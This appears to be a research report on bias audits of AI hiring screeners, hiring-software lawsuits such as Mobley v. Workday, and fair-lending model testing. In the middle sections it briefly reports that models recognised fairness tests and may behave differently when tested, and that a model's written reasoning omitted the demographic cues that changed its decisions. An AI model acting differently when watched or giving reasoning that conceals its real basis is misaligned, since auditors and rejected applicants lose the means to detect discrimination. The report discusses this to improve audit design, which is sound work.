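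Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the men's versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The fairness-trained role did not consistently narrow the gap. Differences by race varied much more between models.

Several cues changed together, so the effect of the name alone can't be isolated from these gaps. For 300 of the résumés, Keita and colleagues therefore combined each sex's name, title and pronouns with each set of descriptive words. The table gives the increase in estimated salary from switching each cue to its male version, with the model acting as an ordinary recruiter.

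| Model | Name, title and pronouns | Descriptive words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | 1.03% | 0.62% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 2.50% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 3.67% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 3.67% |

In the senior role, the name, title and pronouns had a significant effect only for Llama, but the descriptive words mattered for all four models. So a screener given no names could still assign women lower pay if their résumés used different words from men's. How often this would happen is unclear, because a language model wrote most of the descriptive phrases and no human raters checked them. Some phrases, such as "business leader", could also be legitimate reasons for higher pay.

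These results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, because a model could recommend women for interviews slightly more often and still suggest lower salaries for them.

Keita and colleagues also asked for job recommendations, and their results show why an audit needs to measure random variation. The lists for matched men and women had few titles in common, which could reflect random variation rather than steering. In a small check with GPT-4o-mini and eight résumés, the overlap was 0.527 between men's and women's lists and 0.517 between two answers to exactly the same prompt, on a scale where 1 means identical.

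### Summaries that change with the name

An employer might use a language model to summarise résumés and leave the decision to a recruiter or another model. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write 982,656 such summaries. They matched 1,073 synthetic résumés to real job advertisements and gave each résumé eight alternative names that signalled different combinations of race and sex. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that judged how well the applicant suited the job.

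The factual sentences changed little with the name. The fourth sentence varied more, especially with the three open-weight models, but mostly in a small share of cases. In one example, Llama credited an applicant for chief executive with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and with "staff management" under a Black man's.

Two models then scored how well applicants suited the job. The table covers the summaries written by Gemma and shows how often the same applicant passed under one name and failed under another, with a pass mark of 6 out of 10.

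| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the fourth sentence | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Scores based on the résumés differed systematically between groups. With only the fourth sentence, those differences almost disappeared, but individual applicants' scores became less stable, which an audit that compares group averages would miss. Almost none of the summaries contained the applicant's name, so the name must have affected the judges through the summaries' wording.

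Much of this instability isn't specific to names. In 72 to 88% of the cases where a new name greatly changed the tone of the fourth sentence, rerunning the model with the old name did too. Nghiem and colleagues suggest using reruns to find fragile cases. An employer could run each summary twice and have a person review applicants whose results differ, without knowing anyone's race or sex.

### Caste surnames in India

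Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested whether four open-weight models scored applicants differently by caste. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and made 80 versions of each. Some versions had surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which India's constitution protects, and others had comparison surnames. They found no statistically significant association between the type of surname and the scores or shortlisting decisions.

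Individual scores sometimes differed sharply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored one would-be surgeon 30 under the name Rahul Damor, which is from the protected category, and 70 under the name Rahul Tiwari. In another case, the applicant scored 78 with the protected surname and 55 with the comparison surname. Roy and colleagues chose these examples afterwards from a very large number of scores, so they are better evidence of instability than of caste bias.

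A parallel test used 400 first names associated with five racial or ethnic groups in the United States. All 29 significant differences between groups came from one model, Nemotron-3-Ultra. It gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. An employer therefore can't assume that a result for one model applies to another.

### Ties, order and insensitive outcomes

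Results can also differ between studies because researchers ask the models for different kinds of answers. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants one at a time, made yes/no decisions, or ranked four applicants. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the models rated applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that was barely significant before correction.

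This audit is closer to that of Gao and colleagues than it first appears. Seven of the nine significant gaps that study found in favour of Black names were about 1 percentage point or smaller, and it had 24,024 pairs per model to detect them.

When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that differed only in name, the models ranked all four equally every time. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties were not specific to race. To get informative rankings, the researchers had to vary the applicants' qualifications and balance them across groups. This larger test ruled out a hiring penalty as large as one found in an earlier study of charitable aid, but it was not precise enough to rule out a penalty of that size in lending.

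Forbidding ties can create a gap in selection rates between groups. In *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026), nine models compared Australian résumés that had a section on activities and interests with the same résumés without it. When the models had to choose, they mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and one comparison with Anglo applicants produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of the comparisons a tie, and the apparent disadvantage disappeared. But a model with a weak preference might also report a tie. If an employer's system forces a choice, an audit of that system should force one too and show each pair in both orders.

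Each pair of applicants must be tested in both orders because the effect of position differs between studies. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the applicant listed first had an advantage, comparable to or larger than any demographic effect in their rankings. Roy and colleagues found that the applicant listed last had an advantage. When the weaker of two résumés came second, two of the models they tested were more likely to choose it than the stronger one.

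An audit can also miss bias because the outcome it measures barely responds to any change in the résumé. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a résumé for each job. Nemotron-3-Ultra lowered its score for all 14 jobs, but its shortlisting rate fell for only two. A test of that model's yes/no decisions would probably miss a small effect of a name. Webster found that several chatbots that seemed relatively unbiased could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience. An audit should therefore include a change that ought to affect the outcome, and check that it does.

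Finally, a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models an open question about what the rankings were for, and 89% of the answers described a fairness or bias test when the applications were identical, compared with 2% for the varied applications.

### Realistic context

Short prompts may also miss bias that appears in real use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés with different names and instructed them not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the four open-weight models had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points in interview rates. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture produced larger gaps, up to 11 points for Mistral Small.

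GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when given details about Meta. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but in another test gaps returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. All significant gaps favoured Black and female applicants. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description did not remove the gaps.

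The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the name or another cue was changed, and the model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

These gaps are much larger than those in the audits with short prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models but used minimal prompts, so their results don't show whether realistic context still has this effect.

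### Résumés without names

Deleting applicants' names may not remove differences in a model's results for men and women. In an early test, *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga and colleagues collected online biographies and trained classifiers to predict people's occupations from them. Differences between men and women remained after they deleted first names and pronouns. Steed and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues later used the same biographies.

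Removing a detail from a job application may also require removing others that reveal it. Before testing language models on real applications, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) removed colleges, pronouns and mentions of a spouse or children. It also removed the location of jobs held during college, because it could reveal where the applicant had studied.

An applicant's college can affect a model's decision even when the résumé has no name. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni technology network to anonymous résumés. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or had mostly white students (Georgetown or Emory). When the prompt included details about Meta, the open-weight models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. The colleges may also differ in prestige, so this test alone doesn't prove that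 the models were responding to race.

Clubs and volunteering can have similar effects. In Singapore, Tan and colleagues made 4,000 versions of 100 résumés, varying only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed. The 18 models they tested tended to favour résumés with cues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking a model to explain its decision did not reliably reduce the disparities and sometimes increased them.

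In the résumés Tan and colleagues used, spoken languages were a strong clue to ethnicity. Chen and Xiao gave every applicant the same spoken language and varied only the text about activities and interests. The models still identified the intended background 76% of the time. They were always right when the cues were explicit, and right between 9 and 69% of the time when the cues were subtle.

This information had almost no effect on hiring scores. Chen and Xiao estimate that any effect common to the minority groups was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. However, most of their models shortlisted everyone, so the yes/no decisions weren't very informative. The results fit earlier evidence that a model can encode a trait without using it.

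Researchers have tested other cues less. Keita and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-4 ranked résumés lower when they included awards related to disability, and another in which models suggested less prestigious jobs when given text in African American English. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tests awards and organisational roles that suit the applicant's profession but hint at race or gender. These cues make for a harder test than unrelated hobbies do, because they have some legitimate value. None of the audits described here varied career gaps, although a gap could stand in for sex, disability or age.

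### Editing race and gender out of a model's representation

A developer can change how the model represents cues in the résumé instead of deleting them. Karvonen and Marks did this with affine concept editing. They began with short scenarios about invented people whose race and gender were clear from names or explicit statements.

1. At each layer of the network, they averaged the internal values separately for Black and white people.
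2. They scaled the difference between the averages to get a direction $u$ of length 1, and did the same for gender.
3. They found the midpoint $b$ between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
4. While the model read a résumé, they moved every word's internal values $v$ to the midpoint:

$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u.$$

Here $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along the direction. If the white average were 6 and the Black average 2, the midpoint would be 4, and a value of 5.5 would become 4. The rest of the representation would stay the same.

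The edit usually reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two of the four models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

It also reduced the effect of colleges, even though the directions came from scenarios unrelated to colleges. This is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college and used it, because changing the representation changed the decisions.

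The method requires access to the model's internal values, which employers that use a commercial model over the internet usually don't have. It removes only information that lies along the chosen directions, so a more complicated encoding of race could remain. Karvonen and Marks tested only for differences between Black and white applicants and between men and women. An earlier attempt that they discuss reduced bias by about half but worked poorly when the prompt changed.

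### Real applicants and employers' own models

A model can pass every name-swap test and still select groups at very different rates. Suppose a screener accepts applicants who have done an internship and rejects the rest, regardless of name. If 60% of one group and 40% of another have done one, the gap in a paired test is zero but the adverse impact ratio is 0.67.

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of disparity in about 10,000 real applications. The researchers, who work for the hiring software company Eightfold, compared its purpose-built model, Match Score, with nine general language models. They removed names and contact details from the résumés and counted an applicant as selected if the score was at or above that model's median.

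| Model | AUC for predicting hiring success | Lowest ratio between racial groups |
|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.957 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.809 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.774 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.718 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.640 |

The general models saw no names, so their gaps must come from other differences between résumés. The comparison can't separate proxies from real differences in qualifications. Doing that would require a paired test of each suspected cue. Match Score also had the advantage of training on hiring data. "Success" included reaching an on-site interview, so Match Score would have looked more accurate if recruiters had used it to decide whom to interview.

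*PopResume* (2026) tries to separate these effects with synthetic résumés based on US population statistics. It splits a protected trait's effect on the score into a part that passes through education and work experience and a part that passes through name and address. The synthetic résumés are closer to a real applicant pool than identical pairs are. However, the method treats education as legitimate, and the effect of college in Karvonen and Marks's experiment shows that education can also be a proxy.

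None of the name-swap audits tested a model that an employer had fine-tuned on its own past decisions. An employer that fine-tunes a model this way would have to repeat the paired tests on it, using cues that occur in its applicants' résumés, such as a local school or parental leave.

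## Hiring systems in use: published audits and court records

Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had begun building models to rate job applicants in 2014 and had dropped the project by early 2017. It relied on five anonymous people who knew the project. According to them, the models were trained on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured résumés with verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

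Amazon's engineers edited the models to ignore some of these terms but could not rule out that the models would use substitutes. Parasurama and Sedoc's results suggest the worry was reasonable, since their classifier could still predict gender from résumés without names, hobbies or words like "waitress".

Almost everything the public knows about these models comes from that one news story. Amazon did not release the models, their training data or its own tests, so outsiders can't tell how large the penalties were. Reuters's sources said that recruiters looked at the ratings but did not rely on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The case is fairly good evidence that a hiring model can learn proxies for sex from past applications, but it doesn't show that those proxies kept anyone from getting a job.

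### The audit of pymetrics

The company pymetrics let outsiders see much more. Its applicants play short online games that measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the employer's successful staff from other players, then scores applicants by how closely they resemble those staff. If most of the staff are men, the model could learn how men's play differs from women's.

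Pymetrics tests each model for adverse impact before release, using players of its assessment games whose sex and race it knows. If an adverse impact ratio falls below 0.8, it changes the model and tests again. The threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in US guidelines issued in 1978.

In 2021, Wilson and colleagues, a team led from Northeastern University, published an audit of this process, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. They had access to pymetrics's source code, documentation and data. The company passed their checks of whether the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly, whether the models used demographic data as a direct input, and whether an employee could bypass the test by accident or on purpose.

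The audit did not examine whether doing well at the games predicts doing well in the job, so it can't show whether a game measurement is a legitimate predictor or a stand-in for something else. The four-fifths rule compares only pass rates, so a model could rely on a proxy and still pass if its ratios stayed above 0.8. The rule covers race, sex and ethnic group, so passing it doesn't show whether pass rates differ by age or disability.

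Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university, and some of its employees co-authored the paper. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but the audit mostly tested whether pymetrics kept its own promise. An independent auditor might have first asked whether it was the right promise.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires a simpler kind of audit under Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions about hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

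The audit reports an impact ratio, the law's name for the adverse impact ratio, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The auditor divides each category's selection rate by the highest category's rate. An invented example with 450 applicants might give these results for the combinations.

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
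| White men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 150 | 54 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 50 | 14 | 28% | 0.70 |
| Black women | 50 | 11 | 22% | 0.55 |

Calculated by sex alone, the ratio for women would be 0.86, which does not show how rarely the tool selects Black women. The employer would have to publish all these figures but could keep using the tool, because the law sets no minimum ratio.

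The ratio of 0.55 doesn't show which input caused the gap. The tool might reject people who lack a licence that the job requires, or it might mark down graduates of a historically Black college. Either could produce the same table, which records only who applied and whom the tool selected. A ratio of 1 would not rule out a proxy either, because a tool could penalise one feature common among women and reward another, and the two effects could cancel. To find the input responsible, an auditor would have to change one input at a time and rerun the tool, as researchers do in paired-application tests.

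Many tools give scores instead of yes/no decisions. The auditor then calculates the share of each category that scores above the median of all applicants, much as Anzenberg and colleagues did with Eightfold's applicants. This can understate the gap when an employer interviews only the highest scorers. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 54% of the higher-scoring group and 46% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. But if the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, it interviews about 6.02% of the higher-scoring group and 3.98% of the other, a ratio of 0.66.

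### Compliance with the law

Few employers have published audits. For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants about a hiring tool.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use such tools, and an employer can decide for itself that its tool doesn't "substantially assist" decisions and so needs no audit. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart from violations. An employer whose audit shows a large gap also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published ratios probably look better than the unpublished ones.

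Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the city has done little to find violations. In December 2025, the state comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, and 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department.

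### Alleged proxies in *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit can reveal more than a published ratio does, because a court can order a company to hand over data. The most closely watched case over screening software is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in February 2023. Workday sells software that more than 11,500 organisations use to collect and sort job applications.

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. One application, sent at 12:55 a.m., was rejected less than an hour later. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleges that tools like Workday's can infer race and other traits from proxies, including postcode, college and membership of certain groups. His résumé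 lists Morehouse, a historically Black college for men, and his 1995 graduation. He also alleges that personality tests used in the process screen out people with mental health conditions.

Workday argued that Mobley had not disclosed his race or age to the employers. Judge Rita Lin replied that Workday's tools could plausibly have detected both from his degree, graduation year and work history. Her reply concerns only whether his application contained that information. It remains unproven that the software relied on it.

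Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools are not trained to use or identify traits such as race, age or disability. The tools could still rely on proxies for those traits.

The complaint also alleges that Workday's Assessment Connector brings in pymetrics models trained only on a company's existing staff, and that the connector can learn to recommend fewer people from groups an employer disfavours. At a hearing, Workday said the connector only links employers to other companies' tools.

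A newer plaintiff, Jill Hughes, alleges that hiring tools use proxies for physical disability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she claims the tools can detect medical leave, or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, and screen people out because of them. In June 2026, Judge Lin ruled that Hughes had permission to add this theory to the case, without deciding whether it was true.

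### What the court has decided

The 2024 order let Mobley's disparate impact claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the factual allegations are true and asks whether they make a plausible case. Judge Lin found that the number of rejections, their timing and the alleged bias in the training data were enough to meet that standard. She also took into account the literature Mobley cited on biased algorithms, which covered Amazon's abandoned model.

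A run of rejections is weak statistical evidence of discrimination. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024 as more than 356 million applications through Workday and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had this chance of success, only about 1 in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. But some jobs attract far more applicants than average. If the chance were 2%, about 13% of these people would be rejected every time without any discrimination.

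Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool harms a group is not the same as intending the harm. Mobley may ask to restore the claims if evidence of intent emerges.

She also rejected Workday's argument that, as a software vendor, it falls outside the discrimination laws. If employers hand the task of rejecting applicants to a vendor, the vendor can be liable as their agent. She considered a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and doesn't tell the employers. Under Workday's reading, it appeared nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

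The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim as a collective. The collective covers applicants whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend, if the employer received the result or Workday rejected them automatically. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job advertisement and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An applicant with a "low" match could qualify for the collective.

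Workday objected that it had no way to determine applicants' ages. The judge replied that graduation year or employment experience would often be available as a proxy for age, and the court proposed using such information to identify older applicants. The plaintiffs suspect that the software uses the same kind of information against those applicants.

Later rulings have let most of the case proceed. HR Dive reported a decision in March 2026 that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees. In July, the judge refused to let Workday appeal that decision immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A June ruling also allowed claims under California law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there.

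### What discovery has and hasn't produced

None of these rulings decides whether Workday's software discriminates, and the evidence needed to decide that has been slow to arrive. According to the order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026), the plaintiffs asked for six more months in January 2026, saying that Workday's documents were late or incomplete and that the plaintiffs had postponed nearly all their depositions.

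The most useful documents, such as a vendor's own bias tests, may never become public. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a ruling of 29 May 2026 in which Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday give the plaintiffs the data from its bias tests. She held that the data were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected them and used the tests to give legal advice. She also held that Workday had not waived the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a fact sheet.

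For this reason, Maatman and colleagues, lawyers at Duane Morris, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing. Companies that do this can tell customers they test for bias while keeping the results secret, even from people who sue them.

The judge also declined to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to obtain that data from the customers on demand. The plaintiffs had asked some of the customers directly, and some replied that the plaintiffs should get it from Workday. The judge encouraged the two sides to work out a solution.

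She did order Workday to produce its own workforce reports and its documents for the federal office that oversees government contractors. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so these records may show whether it knew of possible disparities. But a workforce report gives the make-up of a company's staff, so it can't show which features a model relied on.

### The dispute over a class action

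On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings, which contain Workday's arguments, not court findings.

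Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those 15,000 people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation, and did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages. If that is right, the plaintiffs don't yet have even an adverse impact ratio for the age claim. They might be able to estimate one from graduation years, but only for applicants whose records include those years.

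The plaintiffs challenge Candidate Skills Match and two other features: Spotlight, which rates how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday also argues that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. This makes it much harder to look for proxies, because a proxy in Spotlight would be poor evidence of one in Candidate Skills Match.

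Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. This undermines any inference from the rejections alone, but it doesn't show that the features are neutral. Most applications fail at any employer, so a feature could noticeably lower older applicants' chances without changing these accounts much.

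Employers can switch the features on and off, which could allow a better test. An analyst could compare the gap in interview rates between older and younger applicants before and after an employer switched on Candidate Skills Match, then make the same comparison over the same period at similar employers that never used it. If the gap widened only where the feature was on, the feature probably caused the change. To test whether graduation year was responsible, the analyst would still have to resubmit the same applications with only that year changed and see whether the ratings changed. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone has done this.

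Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### Other lawsuits over screening software

Arshon Harper makes similar allegations against Sirius XM, a radio company that turned him down for around 150 IT jobs. *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Lawsuits Are About to Explode* (Backaitis, 2025) reports his claim that the company's iCIMS screening software downgraded him because of his race, possibly using his postcode and the schools he attended as proxies. Like Mobley, he infers this from the rejections and from what his applications contained.

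The plaintiffs in a suit against Eightfold rely on consumer protection law instead of discrimination law, so they don't have to prove that any group fared worse. Newser's *Job Seekers Sue Over AI Company's Screening Tech* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers want Eightfold and its clients to reveal what data they use and how they rank applicants. If the plaintiffs win, applicants could learn which facts about them went into a ranking, though a list of inputs would not show how much the ranking relied on each one.

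## How lenders test their models and what the law requires

The agency that enforces the main US law against employment discrimination acts almost entirely on complaints, so an employer can screen applicants with software for years without a government inspection. Financial regulators, by contrast, can send examiners to check a lender's models for discrimination without a complaint, and lenders have for decades employed teams to test their credit models. Because the examinations are confidential, outsiders knew little about these teams' work.

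For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people from this field, including lenders' lawyers and engineers, outside vendors and regulators. They approached more than 100 people through professional networks and referrals, looking for experience in testing models for discrimination. Each interview lasted up to an hour. One researcher coded each transcript, a second checked the coding, and the team grouped about 1,200 coded observations into themes.

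A sample chosen this way can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. The sample included nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators. Participants may also have described their employers too favourably or left out legally sensitive details, and the researchers did not test any models themselves.

### Reviewing a model's variables

Everyone in the study who worked for a lender covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for compliance. Many said their firm first ranks its models by risk and gives the closest review to those that approve or price loans.

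Reviewers ask whether each variable has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, then check how strongly it correlates with protected traits. A former regulator said lenders often keep red, yellow and green lists of variables. Developers can't use red variables, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit.

These reviews should catch obvious proxies. But like other checks of single variables, they can miss a close proxy that correlates only weakly with a protected trait, or a proxy made up of several variables that are each rated green.

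Lenders then review the outcomes of the riskiest models. Common measures include the adverse impact ratio and the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. One lawyer's institution instead compares the default rates a model predicts for each group with the group's past default rates. If the model doesn't widen the gap between groups, the institution considers it low risk.

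That test can pass a model that relies entirely on a proxy. In the earlier example with two postcodes, the postcode-only model predicts an average default rate of 16.8% for group 1 and 13.2% for group 2. This predicted gap of 3.6 points is smaller than the true gap of 10, so the model would pass, even though it approves far fewer people from group 1.

### Keeping demographic data away from model builders

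Many lenders separate the people who build models from those who test them for discrimination. Only the testers see demographic data, in which race is usually estimated from surnames and addresses. Lenders do this because they fear that a developer who knows applicants' race could build it into the model, which would be disparate treatment.

At some lenders, the developers can't see the test results either. One engineer said that when a model failed, the testers told the developers to change it, but the developers didn't know how. Several participants said this arrangement worked for small, simple models but seriously hampers work on complex ones. Another engineer left a job partly because of the arrangement.

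Some lenders are loosening the separation. At one, developers can submit a model to an automated tool that estimates its bias without revealing anyone's race. The lender limits how often they can run the tool, because a developer who ran it 150 times could work out demographic information from the results. For instance, if removing one variable sharply reduced the estimated bias, the developer would learn that the variable probably correlates with race.

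### Searching for a fairer model

When a model shows a disparity, many lenders look for a less discriminatory alternative. Most participants who described a search said they mainly dropped one variable at a time and retrained the model, although this often fails because other variables carry the same information. One engineer called it "an old school method" that no longer works.

A few lenders search much more widely, training thousands of candidate models with different variables and settings, then choosing the fairest one whose performance is within 1 or 2% of the best. They use demographic data only to compare finished models, and lawyers at one firm were comfortable with that. Another firm used generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other, and found them far more effective than dropping variables.

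If a lender searches through several thousand models and picks the fairest, part of that model's advantage is probably luck, so the lender should measure the disparity again on applicants it did not use in the search. Reducing disparities for every group at once is also difficult, because a change that helps one group can hurt another.

### The dispute over accuracy

Participants described frequent arguments about how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model. A vendor called the question "the source of half of my misery in life." The business side usually makes the final decision, and an executive can keep the original model and accept the legal risk.

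Some developers accept no loss in predictive performance. One participant gave an example using the KS statistic. This is the largest gap, at any cut-off, between the share of defaulters and the share of reliable borrowers that a model would reject. A model that rejects 70% of defaulters and 20% of reliable borrowers at its best cut-off has a KS of 0.50. If an alternative rejects 69% of defaulters and the same share of reliable borrowers, its KS is 0.49, and some developers would refuse it.

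The same participant pointed out that lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5 or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they wouldn't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. The comparison suggests that lenders don't consider losses of that size dangerous, but it isn't exact, because an alternative model that starts out slightly worse will also decline over time.

Several participants wanted regulators to set a numerical threshold for judging alternative models. Without one, each lender decides for itself which alternatives are acceptable. Because of the same disagreement, the inspection of Upstart had no agreed standard. A fixed threshold would make it harder for a lender to reject every alternative, but lenders might stop searching once they met it.

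### Why lenders test at all

Participants said that examinations drove this work much more than lawsuits did. A lawyer whose institution is examined "all the time" said it searched for fairer models mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination. Examiners can tell a lender to fix a weakness in its testing and can start formal enforcement if it doesn't.

This also meant that lenders tended to do little beyond what examiners looked for. According to one engineer, firms tested credit models mostly for race and sex because that seemed to satisfy regulators, although the law also covers traits such as age and religion. One lawyer's firm often didn't test models that used ordinary credit data, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change. Other firms put much of their effort into documents justifying disparities to the regulator.

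The evidence that examinations caused lenders to test their models comes from the people who did the testing, and they may underestimate other motives. But participants in different roles gave similar accounts, and one who worked with insurers, which were not required to test regularly, saw little testing there. If these accounts are right, lenders will probably test less when examiners stop asking for tests.

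Examiners' priorities can change quickly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator that examines lenders, announced in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias cases based solely on statistical evidence. According to Black and colleagues, the memo essentially ended the bureau's disparate impact reviews before it had changed any regulation.

### The 2026 change to US credit law

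The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 originally banned credit discrimination based on sex or marital status. Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and other grounds in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the Act, had recognised disparate impact since 1977. Under its official commentary, a practice with a disparate impact could be unlawful even if the lender did not intend to discriminate, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that could not reasonably be met as well by less harmful means.

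The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and in force since 21 July, removes disparate impact from the regulation. Neutral criteria that "function as proxies for protected characteristics" can still break the law, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to help or harm people because of those characteristics. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

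The table shows how the change would probably affect a lender in the postcode example. Other laws could still apply in each case.

| Situation | Regulation B before the change | Regulation B now |
|---|---|---|
| A manager adds postcode to the model to keep out group 1 | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Training gives postcode weight, and nobody checks why | Unlawful if a less harmful model would reasonably serve the lender as well | Lawful without intent |
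| The lender's test shows that postcode only stands in for group, but the lender keeps it because it raises profits | Unlawful if a less harmful model would reasonably serve the lender as well | Depends on whether a court finds intent |
| Every variable is a legitimate predictor, but an equally accurate model would reject fewer people from group 1 | Unlawful to keep the current model | Lawful without intent |

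### What the rule does to proxy testing

No statistical test for proxies measures intent. But when a person chose the variable, a test can provide evidence about the reason. If postcode adds no predictive power once group membership is known, a manager who insisted on using it will struggle to give an innocent explanation. There may be no human reason for including a variable if a training procedure picked it from hundreds of others.

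The rule therefore removes much of the legal pressure to look for accidental proxies, the kind machine learning is most likely to produce. It could even discourage testing, because a lender that finds a proxy and keeps using it creates evidence that it knew. The judge in the Workday case held that knowledge isn't the same as intent, but a plaintiff would still use that evidence. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could add to a firm's legal risk.

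Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still use "proxy analysis", which here means estimating the demographic make-up of their applicants. The bureau declined because it thought the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It also left it to the courts to decide whether statistical imbalances alone could prove intentional discrimination.

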